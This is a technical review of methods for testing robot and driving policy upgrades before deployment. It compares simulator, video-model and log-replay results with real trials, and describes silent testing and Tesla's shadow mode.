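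### Simulated rates that are too low

In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. They reconstructed a real workspace from a short video and ran three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing two pieces of fruit onto a plate. The simulator ranked the policies correctly for both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real rates, except in one case where they were equal.

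These figures come from only 15 trials per policy on each task, so one trial is worth 6.7 percentage points and each gap amounts to one or two trials. With only three policies, even a correlation of 0.99 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results are encouraging, but a simulator that was only moderately accurate would produce similar ones.

*X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes a test of one policy on eight tasks. Testing a single policy can show whether a simulator predicts which tasks are difficult, but not whether it predicts which of two policies is better. On five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that require precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, lowered the correlation to 0.74. The report's headline figure of 0.84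 is based on a score that also gives credit for partial progress.

Two of the tasks show how results in simulation and on hardware differed. The robot put a spoon into a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of the simulated ones. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first attempt, while the simulated robot needed about ten attempts in one example and behaved similarly in nearly every episode. The robot placed a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. A failed attempt in the simulator could fold the legs of the glasses, a situation the policy had not learned to handle.

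If retries don't make things worse, a policy can compensate for an inaccurate simulator by trying again, so the success rate alone may not reveal the inaccuracy. Engineers should therefore compare retry counts as well as success rates between simulation and hardware. They should also be careful about rejecting a candidate for retrying too often in a sandbox test, because the active version may retry just as often there, even if it rarely does so on the real arm.

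X Square Robot had calibrated the simulator by replaying recorded movements and adjusting the simulated controller until the paths of the simulated and real arms differed by only millimetres. This confirms that the simulated arm moves correctly through free space, but not that the simulator models friction, flexibility and impacts correctly. *X2Real Technical Report* acknowledges that the settings with the smallest path error may not be the best for handling objects.

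### The advantage of training in the simulator

Whether a simulator overestimates or underestimates a policy may depend partly on the policy's training data. Hickok's four learned policies had trained on simulated demonstrations, and the simulator overestimated all of them. The policies in the other two studies had trained on real demonstrations for their tasks, and the simulators mostly underestimated them. A network usually performs best on images and movements similar to those in its training data, so a policy trained in a simulator has an advantage when tested there.

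This explanation is only partial. The heavy simulated bin made Hickok's tasks easier regardless of what the policies had trained on. Peng and colleagues also trained their policies on simulated demonstrations, but their simulator estimated overall task success almost exactly and overestimated only safe success.

The effect would matter if, for example, the warehouse arm's active version had learned from real picks and engineers added a million simulated picks to the candidate's training data. The candidate might then score higher in the sandbox because it was trained on the simulator's images, even if it is no better on the real arm. Engineers could check for this by testing both versions in a second simulator that neither was trained in.

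### Simulators built from a video

Building an accurate simulator by hand takes time, so researchers are trying to automate the work. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a scene from a single video. Its software finds each object, generates a three-dimensional model of it, and places the models in a physics simulator. This takes about five minutes per object.

The researchers tested five pretrained policies on four easier tasks. For three harder tasks, they fine-tuned three of the policies on 50 real demonstrations per task. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. When they scored the steps within each task separately, the mean correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95. One difficult step can make a long task fail, so an overall success rate may not show that the simulator handles the other steps well.

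Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system for reconstructing scenes, and report a mean correlation of about 0.3, more than 0.59 lower. The comparison was not entirely even, because PolaRiS achieves better agreement if engineers first fine-tune each policy briefly on its simulated images, and the researchers left this step out for both systems. Leaving it out makes sense for an upgrade, because a candidate fine-tuned to suit the simulator is no longer the network engineers plan to install.

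An image shows an object's shape but not its weight, so the software in *SimFoundry* uses a model that interprets images and text to estimate properties such as mass and friction. The estimates will often be good enough for a mug, but a cardboard box can look the same whether it is empty or full of books. A wrong weight can change the results considerably, as the lighter bin did in Hickok's trials. An operator that already weighs its packages could use the real weights instead.

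A simulator that agrees well with real trials in one workspace also may not do so in another. Hickok cites a later test of SIMPLER, the system that introduced the MMRV, in which SIMPLER's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with new trials on real robots. Operators therefore have to check a simulator with their own robots and objects, even if the published correlation is high.

### Video models as simulators

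Some researchers replace the physics engine with a video-generating network trained on recordings of robots and the commands they received. A test starts with an image of the scene. The candidate receives the image and outputs its next movements, and the network predicts what the camera would show if the robot made them. The candidate then responds to the predicted images, and this closed loop continues until the task ends.

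This method doesn't require testers to build models of the objects or measure their friction, so it could be useful for materials that physics engines simulate poorly, such as crumpled plastic bags. The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind has used the company's video model Veo to evaluate its own robot policies in this way. Testers could also edit the first image, for example by putting a person's hand on the conveyor belt, and check whether the candidate would still move towards it. This would put nobody at risk, but the result would need to be confirmed on a real arm with a dummy hand.

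A video network can also predict physically impossible motion, such as a box rising with a gripper that closed beside it. Hickok, citing Xu and colleagues' *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), writes that published networks of this kind often predict success for attempts that failed in reality. Small errors may also accumulate over a long task, since each predicted image depends on earlier ones.

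Success is also harder to judge from video than in a physics simulator. The simulator stores the position of every object, so software can check whether the box is in the right place. A video contains only images, so a person or another model has to judge the result, and may not notice that the box is slightly outside its target area or hidden behind the arm.

A short calculation shows how these errors affect a comparison. Let *q* be a version's true success rate, *s* the chance that a true success counts as one, and *f* the chance that a true failure also counts as a success. The measured rate is then

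*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30, true rates of 80% and 90% become 82% and 88.5%. The ranking is still right, but the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.5.

A simulation run by a video network can rank two versions of a policy in the wrong order if they fail in different ways. Suppose the active version succeeds 80% of the time on hardware and its failures are obvious, so the simulation counts only 10% of them as successes. The candidate succeeds 75% of the time, but it misses by millimetres, and the simulation counts half of its failures as successes. The simulated success rates are then 82% for the active version and 87.5% for the candidate, although the candidate is worse. To detect this, engineers could replay real failures of both versions through the video network and count how many turn into successes.

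### What the trials mean for an upgrade

In most of these comparisons, the policies differed greatly. In Hickok's trials, success rates on hardware ranged from 16% to 64%. A candidate and its predecessor may be only three percentage points apart, and a simulator that ranks very different policies correctly can still miss a difference that small.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a simulator's error varies from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 8 points, independently of how good each policy is. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is about 20/√(20² + 8²) = 0.93. If the policies are versions of one network and the standard deviation is only 3 points, the expected correlation falls to about 0.35. The real figure for an upgrade may be higher, because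 the simulator's flaws probably affect two similar versions in similar ways, and shared errors cancel out in a comparison.

A simulator with a low MMRV can also misrank the two policies that engineers need to compare. With five policies, a value of 0.018 could mean that the simulator reversed one pair whose real success rates were 4.5 points apart. If those were the candidate and the active version, the engineers would choose the worse one.

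Some of the paired trials do include a policy and its successor. Peng and colleagues tested both π0 and π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Adding up the runs over both tasks and both forms gives these totals:

| | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes, simulation | 47 of 120 | 61 of 120 |
| Safe successes, robot | 38 of 120 | 60 of 120 |
| Runs with a violation, simulation | 15 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
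| Runs with a violation, robot | 38 of 120 | 40 of 120 |

π0.5 completed more tasks safely in simulation, and the improvement on the robot was even larger. It also committed a third fewer violations in simulation, but no fewer on the robot. The simulated decrease is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even so, π0.5 would have passed a gate like the one suggested earlier for the warehouse arm, which allows a candidate no more simulated collisions than the active version. The engineers might then have expected a safer robot, without knowing that either version would break a rule in about a third of its runs.

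Hickok's agent and Galaxea 0.5 are another useful pair, because the agent adds new planning software to an existing grasping network. In the simulator, the agent solved 10 layouts on which Galaxea 0.5 failed, and failed on 2 that Galaxea 0.5 solved, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). On the real arm, the numbers were 10 and 5, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). The simulator therefore showed the improvement but revealed fewer of the layouts on which the new system was worse. Engineers often want to know about those layouts most before they replace a working version.

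Successive versions of one policy resemble an ordinary upgrade even more closely. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per task and tested each version in simulation. On the clutter tasks, safe success rose steadily from 64% to 80%. On the full cabinet tasks, the share of runs with a violation was, in order, 34%, 32%, 42% and 30%. With 105 runs per version, much of this variation may be noise. But a team already using the 20-demonstration version might reject the next one for safety reasons and accept the one after it. The researchers ran only the final version on the robot, so nobody knows whether the violation rate on hardware followed the same pattern.

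A violation rate can also rise because a candidate has become more capable. Before fine-tuning, π0 touched a relevant object in 56% of its simulated runs and broke a rule in 30% of those, or 17% of all runs. After fine-tuning, it touched an object in 96% of runs and broke a rule in 25% of those, or 24% of all runs. The overall rate rose only because π0 touched objects more often. Engineers should therefore record how often each version touches an object, as well as how often it breaks a rule. Otherwise, their gate may favour a version that breaks fewer rules only because it rarely touches anything.

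An operator can test how well its simulator predicts the effects of small upgrades, because it has usually retired several earlier versions and kept their service records. It can run these versions in the simulator and check whether the results match their ranking, success rates and violations in service. This requires only computing time. The records have to be compared carefully, since a version that worked mainly before Christmas handled different packages from one that worked in March. If the simulator doesn't distinguish the good upgrades from the bad ones among last year's versions, the engineers shouldn't use it to decide on the next upgrade.

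## What replayed logs predict about acting in the loop

Engineers who can't rely on a simulator can use log replay instead. Replay can also stand in for a shadow run, since both test the candidate on situations that a person or another controller created, and it is the best-measured substitute. Researchers have compared replay scores with closed-loop results for many driving planners and robot policies. Scores based on distance from the recorded path predict closed-loop driving poorly. Scores based on collisions, road edges and progress predict it better, but can still miss failures that build up from a planner's own small errors.

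Unlike a shadow run, replay leaves out live timing, current conditions and the load on the robot's computer. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that computer load can change results even in a driving simulator. The path-tracking program stopped each calculation after 0.05 seconds of clock time, so the same test could end differently when the computer was busy.

Conditions can matter as much as timing. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded demonstrations for a small robot arm at about 500 lux and tested the trained policies in a dimmer room. One group of policies started moving in 2 of 50 trials in the dim room, but in 16 of 50 under brighter light. Recordings made in the original light could not have revealed this difference, but a shadow run in the dim room might have.

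### Distance, collisions and progress

A driving planner usually outputs the positions it wants the car to reach over the next few seconds. The displacement error is the distance between these positions and the ones the recorded driver reached. With planned positions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and recorded positions *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the average displacement error is

(|*p*₁ − *r*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *r*ₙ|)/*n*,

and the final displacement error is |*p*ₙ − *r*ₙ|.

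Suppose a recorded driver moves from the middle lane of a motorway into the left one, 3.5 metres away. A planner that safely takes the right lane, which is also free, has a final displacement error of 7 metres, the distance between its end position and the recorded one. A planner that chooses the left lane but goes 1 metre too far, leaves the road and scrapes the barrier has an error of only 1 metre.

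Robot arms have the same problem. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that moves a bottle. The gripper has to line up precisely with the bottle's mouth, but can then carry the bottle at almost any height. Carrying takes up most of the recording, so harmless differences in height make up most of the average error.

NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, avoids this problem by checking each plan's consequences. A planner receives the sensor data from one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. Software then moves the car along the plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The collision check asks whether the car would cause a crash, and the drivable-area check asks whether it stays on the road. The progress score measures how far the plan takes the car along its route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026),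 in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for the original version of the combined score:

*N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*K* + 5*P*)/12.

Here *N* is the result of the collision check, *D* of the drivable-area check, *T* of a check on the time left before a possible collision, and *K* of a comfort check, and *P* is progress. The scores run from 0 to 1. The plan that hits the barrier scores 0 because it leaves the road, while the plan that uses the right lane can score 1. A plan that makes 80% of the expected progress but is otherwise perfect scores 0.92.

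### How well the scores predict driving

Codevilla and colleagues, among the first to study the question, found in 2018 only a limited correlation between errors on recordings and success in the CARLA driving simulator, but they used its simplest towns and considered only steering errors. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a driving network on 36 longer CARLA routes. Its main closed-loop measure was the driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions.

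Two metrics from the 2018 study were poor predictors of the driving score. One sorts steering commands into left, straight and right and counts mismatches with the expert. Its absolute correlation with the driving score was only 0.22. The other counts an error when the steering angle differs from the expert's by more than 10%, and its absolute correlation was 0.56.

Aich and colleagues improved on both by giving more weight to errors in situations where the network is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and measuring how much the outputs varied. Their metric had a correlation of 0.69, which is 0.08 higher than that of the best earlier metric they tested. When they estimated uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

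These correlations may be too optimistic for an ordinary upgrade. Some of the 82 variants drove with 10% to 30% of the network switched off. Including them widens the range of results, which usually raises a correlation. The researchers also optimised the new metric's weights. If they used the same 82 variants, part of the improvement comes from fitting the metric to the data used to test it. On small real vehicles, the metric had the highest correlations in short staged tests, but an unweighted error correlated better with the driving score on longer outdoor routes.

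Wang and colleagues compared the published NAVSIM scores of eight planners with their driving scores from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90, and NAVSIM put only 3 of the 28 pairs of planners in the wrong order. With eight planners, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.55 to 0.98.

Displacement error did much worse. A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1 with driving performance, since smaller errors should mean better driving. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven planners, but the correlation calculated from their table is −0.14. Neither value differs significantly from zero.

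Progress had the highest correlation of the individual NAVSIM scores:

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving |
|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 0.45 |

All eight planners scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on the collision check, so it could hardly separate them. The low figure for collisions therefore doesn't mean that collisions matter little.

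The planner SafeDrive had the best results on all three safety checks but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because the simulator can penalise slow driving. Their data don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two planners that beat it in closed-loop driving, and the version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the driving score. The cause of SafeDrive's lower rank is therefore unknown.

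The eight planners also have different designs, whereas a candidate is often a retrained copy of the active version. Wang and colleagues cite work at the self-driving company Waymo that found a regular relation between replay error and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but not across families. This suggests that replay might work better for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing unrelated planners. But the Waymo researchers varied the amount of data and computing power, and two versions trained with similar amounts of both may differ in ways that replay doesn't show.

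### Turns that succeed in replay and fail in the loop

Gao and colleagues tested driving models on one basic manoeuvre, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. They collected 269 turns from three simulators that recreate real streets as photorealistic scenes. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, the plans of four leading models succeeded 86% to 95% of the time under a strict rule. When the same models drove the turns themselves, they passed between 9% and 68%, although the rule was more lenient:

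| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |

NAVSIM's ranking of the models nearly matches HUGSIM's and is the exact reverse of AlpaSim's. Part of this disagreement comes from the simulators. WA-JEPA's and DrivoR's developers report results on HUGSIM, while garage's developers report results on AlpaSim, and each model did best on the simulator its developers used. The closed-loop results are therefore also an imperfect guide to real driving. But replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns, so nearly all the turns were possible.

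The recorded turns are easier for two reasons. In about half of NAVSIM's samples, the car is already turning, and nearly every plan continues the turn. In the others, a car that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds. In one sample, the driver turned 50 degrees right, but a version of garage that planned to go straight still scored 0.95.

The models also plan worse from positions they have reached themselves. Gao and colleagues measured how often garage's planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a 1-metre corridor around the human path. Inside junctions, this happened in 2% to 3% of images when the car was where the human driver had been, and in 12% when garage was driving. The disagreement bound allows for this kind of drift.

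To find out which errors cause a turn to fail, the researchers moved the simulated car at the junction entry during turns that a model normally passed. Shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres made only one of 176 runs fail. Rotating it by 4 degrees made the garage model fail 3 of 17 turns, the researchers' own model 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. The first two models failed only when the car was rotated towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA only when it was rotated towards the outside.

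Geometry helps explain why heading matters more. A car that starts 5 centimetres too far left but points in the right direction stays 5 centimetres off its path, while a car that points 4 degrees off moves about 7 centimetres further from its path with every metre. After 20 metres without a correction, the second car is 1.4 metres away, which may be enough to hit a kerb or a parked car. The models corrected the error, but not enough.

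Gao and colleagues confirmed this by rotating each plan in the failed turns by the car's heading error, typically 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of the 71 turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued only 3.

The missing correction would be hard to spot in a shadow run. At a point 10 metres ahead, 0.7 degrees corresponds to only 12 centimetres, much less than the difference between two acceptable ways of taking the turn. As with the balancing robot, the log contains few situations with larger errors, in which the missing correction would be obvious.

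*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds such situations by generating them. Its test first scores a plan from a recorded position, then scores further plans from synthetic camera views nearby. The test used 4,164 synthetic views for 244 recorded starting points, and its scores correlated strongly with results in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. The second version of NAVSIM uses such views, and the scores in the table above include them, but those scores did not predict the failed turns. This is probably because the software renders the views in advance, near the human driver's path, so a planner never has to continue from the result of its own plan.

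### Robot arms that never start

Cowling's experiments show an even larger gap between replay results and performance on the real arm. The task was to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of robot policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 trained versions on 25 recordings kept out of training, and ran 930 trials on the real arm. The group with the lowest error on the recordings succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

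In 96% of this group's trials, the arm never moved. The policies had learned from recordings that began with a short pause before the person moved the arm. Staying still is correct during the pause, so a policy that never moves scores well there. For the rest of the recording, the arm is already moving and the policy only has to continue. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, although the scores on recordings got slightly worse.

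Replay error was a better guide to success once the arm had started moving. Two policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error on the recordings, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all trials and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only trials in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%.

The results for retrained copies are the most relevant to upgrades. Cowling trained four copies of SmolVLA on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their replay errors differed by about 1%, but the copies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials. Among copies trained on the same amount of data, replay error didn't predict success for any of the policies. Most copies had only ten trials, so small differences in success would be hard to detect, but the difference between 2 and 10 is large enough to matter.

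Other experiments have found better agreement between prediction error and success on real robots. In *The Great March 100* (2026), a set of 100 robot tasks, models with lower prediction error succeeded more often. But only three models were compared, and they may have differed so much in ability that almost any reasonable score would have detected it.

### When recorded demonstrations were enough

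In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used replay to choose how stiffly a robot arm follows its policy's commands. A stiffer arm moves more forcefully towards each target position and gives way less. Engineers often keep the stiffness they used when recording demonstrations, even if the trained policy gives more forceful commands than the human demonstrator did.

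The researchers show the policy the recorded images and compare its proposed actions with the person's. A simple model of the arm, fitted to the same recordings, estimates the effort and energy each set of actions would require. If the policy's effort is *U* times a limit set from the demonstrations, its actions should be divided by *U*. Keeping the actions and dividing the arm's stiffness by *U*² can achieve a similar effect. For *U* = 1.2, the stiffness falls to 69% of its original value. The energy estimate may require a larger reduction.

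To check whether recordings were sufficient, Yang and colleagues also calculated the stiffness from closed-loop runs in a simulator. These are the results for three groups of tasks:

| | Goals | Objects | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness factor from recordings | 0.699 | 0.461 | 0.531 |
| Stiffness factor from closed-loop runs | 0.646 | 0.460 | 0.546 |
| Success with the first factor | 89.0% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
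| Success with the second factor | 89.7% | 86.3% | 88.1% |

The stiffness factors calculated from recordings and in closed loop differed by at most 0.053, and that difference hardly affected success. Average success was about 88% with either factor, compared with 78.5% at the original stiffness. On a real arm, the stiffness calculated from recordings raised success from 20 to 29 of 40 trials, but the researchers didn't calculate a closed-loop value there.

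Recordings were probably enough because the question was limited. The method needs only one number per task, which summarises many proposed actions, so errors in individual actions matter little. Each prediction also starts from a recorded state and covers a short sequence of actions, 0.4 seconds in the simulated tasks, so errors have little time to build up. The arm's exact position may also matter less for how forcefully a policy moves the arm than for whether it will grasp an object.

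Yang and colleagues still had to run the robot to learn that the softer arm worked better, because the replay didn't predict the success rate. A shadow run could answer a similarly limited question, such as whether a candidate for the warehouse arm approaches packages faster than the active version and needs a lower speed setting.

### Which differences to log

A single average divergence hides most of what these experiments found important. Engineers should keep several separate measures, starting with whether the candidate would begin a task. After the warehouse arm receives a new pile, the software can record whether each version proposes a movement within the first second. Cowling suggests a similar test on stored recordings but has not yet tried it. If the software instead averages over the whole task, a candidate that would never start may look normal, because the active version soon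 moves the arm and the candidate then receives input from a task already in progress.

Errors just before contact are also worth measuring separately. Huang and colleagues used a model that interprets images and text to find the critical parts of recorded tasks, such as a grasp or an insertion, and ignored errors elsewhere. Across 27 versions of robot policies in a simulator, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.78. It reached −0.87 when the researchers also allowed for small differences in timing and combined successive predictions as the robot would. For the warehouse arm, this means logging differences in contact point and tool angle separately from differences in the path towards the package.

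The method was less reliable on real robots when different people had recorded the training data and the test recordings. For one task, pulling out a plug in new surroundings, versions with larger errors on the test recordings tended to perform the task better. A shadow run compares the candidate with the active version instead of a human demonstrator, so a divergence at a critical moment may reflect a different style of grasping rather than a worse grasp.

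Some useful measures need no comparison with another version. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, tested 281 policies in about 1,700 real trials in which a robot hand picked up a network cable and plugged it in. Of 67 measures calculated from recordings, only five reliably predicted successful insertion, and only among 21 versions of one kind of policy. All five were lower when the predicted path was short, direct and smooth, and lower values went with more successful insertion (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80). The five overlap so much that an engineer could log just one. None of the 67 measures predicted whether the hand would pick up the cable, perhaps because recordings can't reproduce what happens when the fingers first touch it.

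For a vehicle, the log should include the size and direction of the difference in planned heading between the candidate and the active version, grouped by place. Suppose the candidate plans an average of 0.7 degrees further left at junction entries, while individual differences vary with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A single entry wouldn't reveal this bias, but 100 independent entries would, because their average would have a standard error of only 0.2 degrees. Averaging the size of the differences without their direction would hide the bias. Engineers can't tell from the log which version is right, but they can test those junctions in a simulator with the car starting a few degrees off.

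The software should also run the collision, drivable-area and progress checks on both versions' plans and store each result separately. A candidate that would avoid two more collisions but make 10% less progress than the active version might get the same combined score, yet behave very differently in traffic. These checks and the repeated calculations that measure the candidate's uncertainty can run after the vehicle's shift. Engineers could then start by reviewing the scenes in which the candidate is uncertain and its plan differs from the active version's.

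## What shadow runs in the field have shown

Engineers have run driving software in shadow mode on real cars for about a decade, but few have published what they found. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have published the fullest account of a method, which they demonstrated on a few simulated and staged scenes. Tesla has far more cars and has described its shadow mode publicly since 2016, but it doesn't appear to have published how often the software's decisions were right.

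### A virtual car beside the real one

An ordinary shadow run only logs the candidate's outputs, whereas the Darmstadt method, silent testing, uses them to drive a virtual car. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, credit the concept to Wachenfeld and Winner, who named it Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed it into a working system. A person or an earlier automated system can drive the real car, so the method can also test an upgrade while the active version drives.

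The virtual car starts with the real car's position and speed. The candidate receives the real sensor data, and its commands move the virtual car. Once it makes a different choice from the driver, the two cars separate and the sensor data no longer fit, because they give distances from the real car. Wang therefore converts them to the virtual car's position. On a straight road, if the real car is at *x*, the virtual car at *x*′ and the sensors measure a distance *d* to an object ahead, the object's distance from the virtual car is

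*d*′ = *d* + *x* − *x*′.

If the cars also point in different directions, the software has to rotate the measurements as well.

Suppose the traffic is moving at 20 metres per second. The driver keeps that speed, while the candidate brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared. After three seconds, the virtual car is 9 metres behind the real one. A lorry 30 metres ahead of the real car is now 39 metres ahead of the virtual car, as it would be if the real car had braked. But a car following 12 metres behind the real one is only 3 metres behind the virtual one, and half a second later the following car drives through the virtual car. The following car's driver would normally have braked too, but didn't because the real car never slowed down.

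The conversion corrects the geometry but not other people's behaviour. It also can't add anything the real sensors missed, such as a pedestrian hidden from the real car by a parked van but visible from the virtual car's position.

Wang limits these errors with two settings. The lifetime is how long a virtual car runs before the software discards it, and the birth cycle is the time between successive starts. With a lifetime of three seconds and a birth cycle of one second, three virtual cars run at once, each with a different starting point. In the example above, a three-second lifetime would remove the virtual car before the false collision, but it would also hide some real faults. A candidate that drifts sideways at 0.25 metres per second needs four seconds to move a metre, so its virtual car might never reach the edge of the lane.

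The virtual car also reduces drift in a candidate's internal state, because it carries out the candidate's commands. Engineers still have to start each new virtual car with a suitable internal state, and the result depends on how accurately the software models the car's motion.

### How silent testing finds critical events

Weber and colleagues describe four modules that reduce hours of driving to a few saved scenes. The trajectory comparison module measures the distance between the candidate's planned path and the real car's path, and forwards the scene if the distance exceeds a threshold. The world correction module then reconstructs what was really there, either during the drive or afterwards, because the candidate may have reacted sensibly to a false detection, such as by braking for a pedestrian that turned out, from closer up, to be a road sign. The assessment module measures how dangerous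 the candidate's choice would have been, and the scenario save module stores the scenes that remain.

The simplest measure of danger, whether the virtual car hits something, would overlook near misses. Wang uses a set of triggers based on a criticality index. Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, describes a measure of this general kind, which is based on acceleration and considers several ways to avoid a crash. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 10 metres per second needs to brake at only 2 metres per second squared from 25 metres away, but at more than 6 from 8 metres away. If the next lane is free, a gentle swerve may be enough even at 8 metres, so a measure that considers only braking would exaggerate the danger.

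The cause of a trigger may occur several seconds before the trigger fires. Wang's system therefore includes a ring buffer, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest data, so the software can save the seconds before the trigger without storing the whole drive.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that VAAFO finds scenes that are risky for the automated system but not for human drivers. If the candidate and the driver both pass a cyclist too closely, their paths hardly differ, so the comparison module discards the scene. Comparing an upgrade with the old version makes such misses more likely, because two versions of one network are more likely to share a fault than a network and a person are. Engineers can reduce this risk by measuring danger in every scene, including those where the versions agree.

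Shadow runs can also raise false alarms. Weber and colleagues give an example in which another road user continues along its recorded path and hits the virtual car, although the candidate did nothing wrong. They note that people have to remove such scenes by hand.

### What the Darmstadt trials measured

In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) applied silent testing to two simulated cases and one real drive. The triggers found critical scenes while the car was moving, so the method can work during a drive, not only on recordings.

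Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, extended it in two studies. In the first, they tested lane-detection software on images altered to mislead it, and their measures identified its failures. In the second, pedestrians crossed a road in front of a real car at several levels of danger. Running several virtual cars with different starting states revealed more unsafe scenes, particularly ones in which the sensors were likely to report objects that didn't exist. A false object that appears for only half a second could be harmless to a virtual car 50 metres away but make one 15 metres away brake hard.

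In both papers, the researchers selected or constructed the test scenes, much as in the experiments with planted faults. The results are good evidence that silent testing can find a dangerous choice without endangering anyone. They don't establish how many dangerous faults it would find or miss in 100,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, or how many false alarms people would have to sort through.

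In 2021, Weber and colleagues knew of no implementation of VAAFO for city traffic. According to Wang's project page, later demonstrations in the German research project VVM covered both city streets and motorways. Cities are harder because more people nearby could react to the virtual car if they could see it.

The saved scenes also depend on the candidate that produced them. If version 2 brakes too late at roundabouts, the archive fills with roundabout scenes. Version 3 may handle these well but fail at motorway exits, which the archive hardly covers. Engineers can use the old scenes to check that a fault has not returned, but each candidate needs its own shadow run.

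A related design, the "Shadow System" in *Validation of vehicles with automated features* (2023), records the driver's control commands separately from the automated system's. Researchers can then compare how each would steer in the same situation. The driver can take over at any time.

### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla announced its shadow mode in October 2016, along with new computers and sensors for all its cars. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the self-driving software would run without controlling the car and gather data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped eventually to show regulators a statistically significant amount of data in favour of the software, after which it could be allowed to control the car.

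According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the cars would log only the occasions when the Autopilot software would have acted, and compare them with what the driver did. Such a log can show when the software would have acted unnecessarily, but it would omit the moments when the driver braked hard and the software would not have acted. Those moments may be the most important, and the cars can capture them only if the driver's braking also triggers a recording.

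Tesla described its shadow mode more fully in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about the year to the end of November 2017. Automotive Testing Technology International published long extracts in February 2018. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing its technology in shadow mode during normal driving. Features ran in the background without operating the controls, and the company compared them with the existing Autopilot and with human drivers. The comparison with Autopilot sets a candidate against the active version, as in a robot upgrade. Tesla also reported no tests in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year.

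The "billions of miles" of driving data mentioned in the letter refers to the data Tesla could draw on from its customers' cars, not necessarily to the distance any one version ran in shadow mode. A feature that ran on a tenth of the fleet for a month would have covered far less. Neither the 2016 announcement nor the published extracts say how the software must differ from the driver for a car to upload a recording.

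Tesla's latest large collection of safety evidence is very different from the 2016 plan. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard that supports its application for European approval, lists eight studies of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that drives while a person watches. The studies cover driving with the system in control, and none is a comparison from shadow mode. They include nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025, and the rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla's engineers also drove more than 793,000 miles with the system in eight European countries, without a collision that the company attributes to the system.

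Unlike the earlier descriptions of shadow mode, these are measurements, but Tesla produced them itself. The company compared driving on the same types of road, but acknowledges that it could not control across the fleet for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of each situation. If people switch the system on more often in light traffic, part of its measured advantage comes from the traffic. A driver was also supervising, so the collision rates are for the system and the person together.

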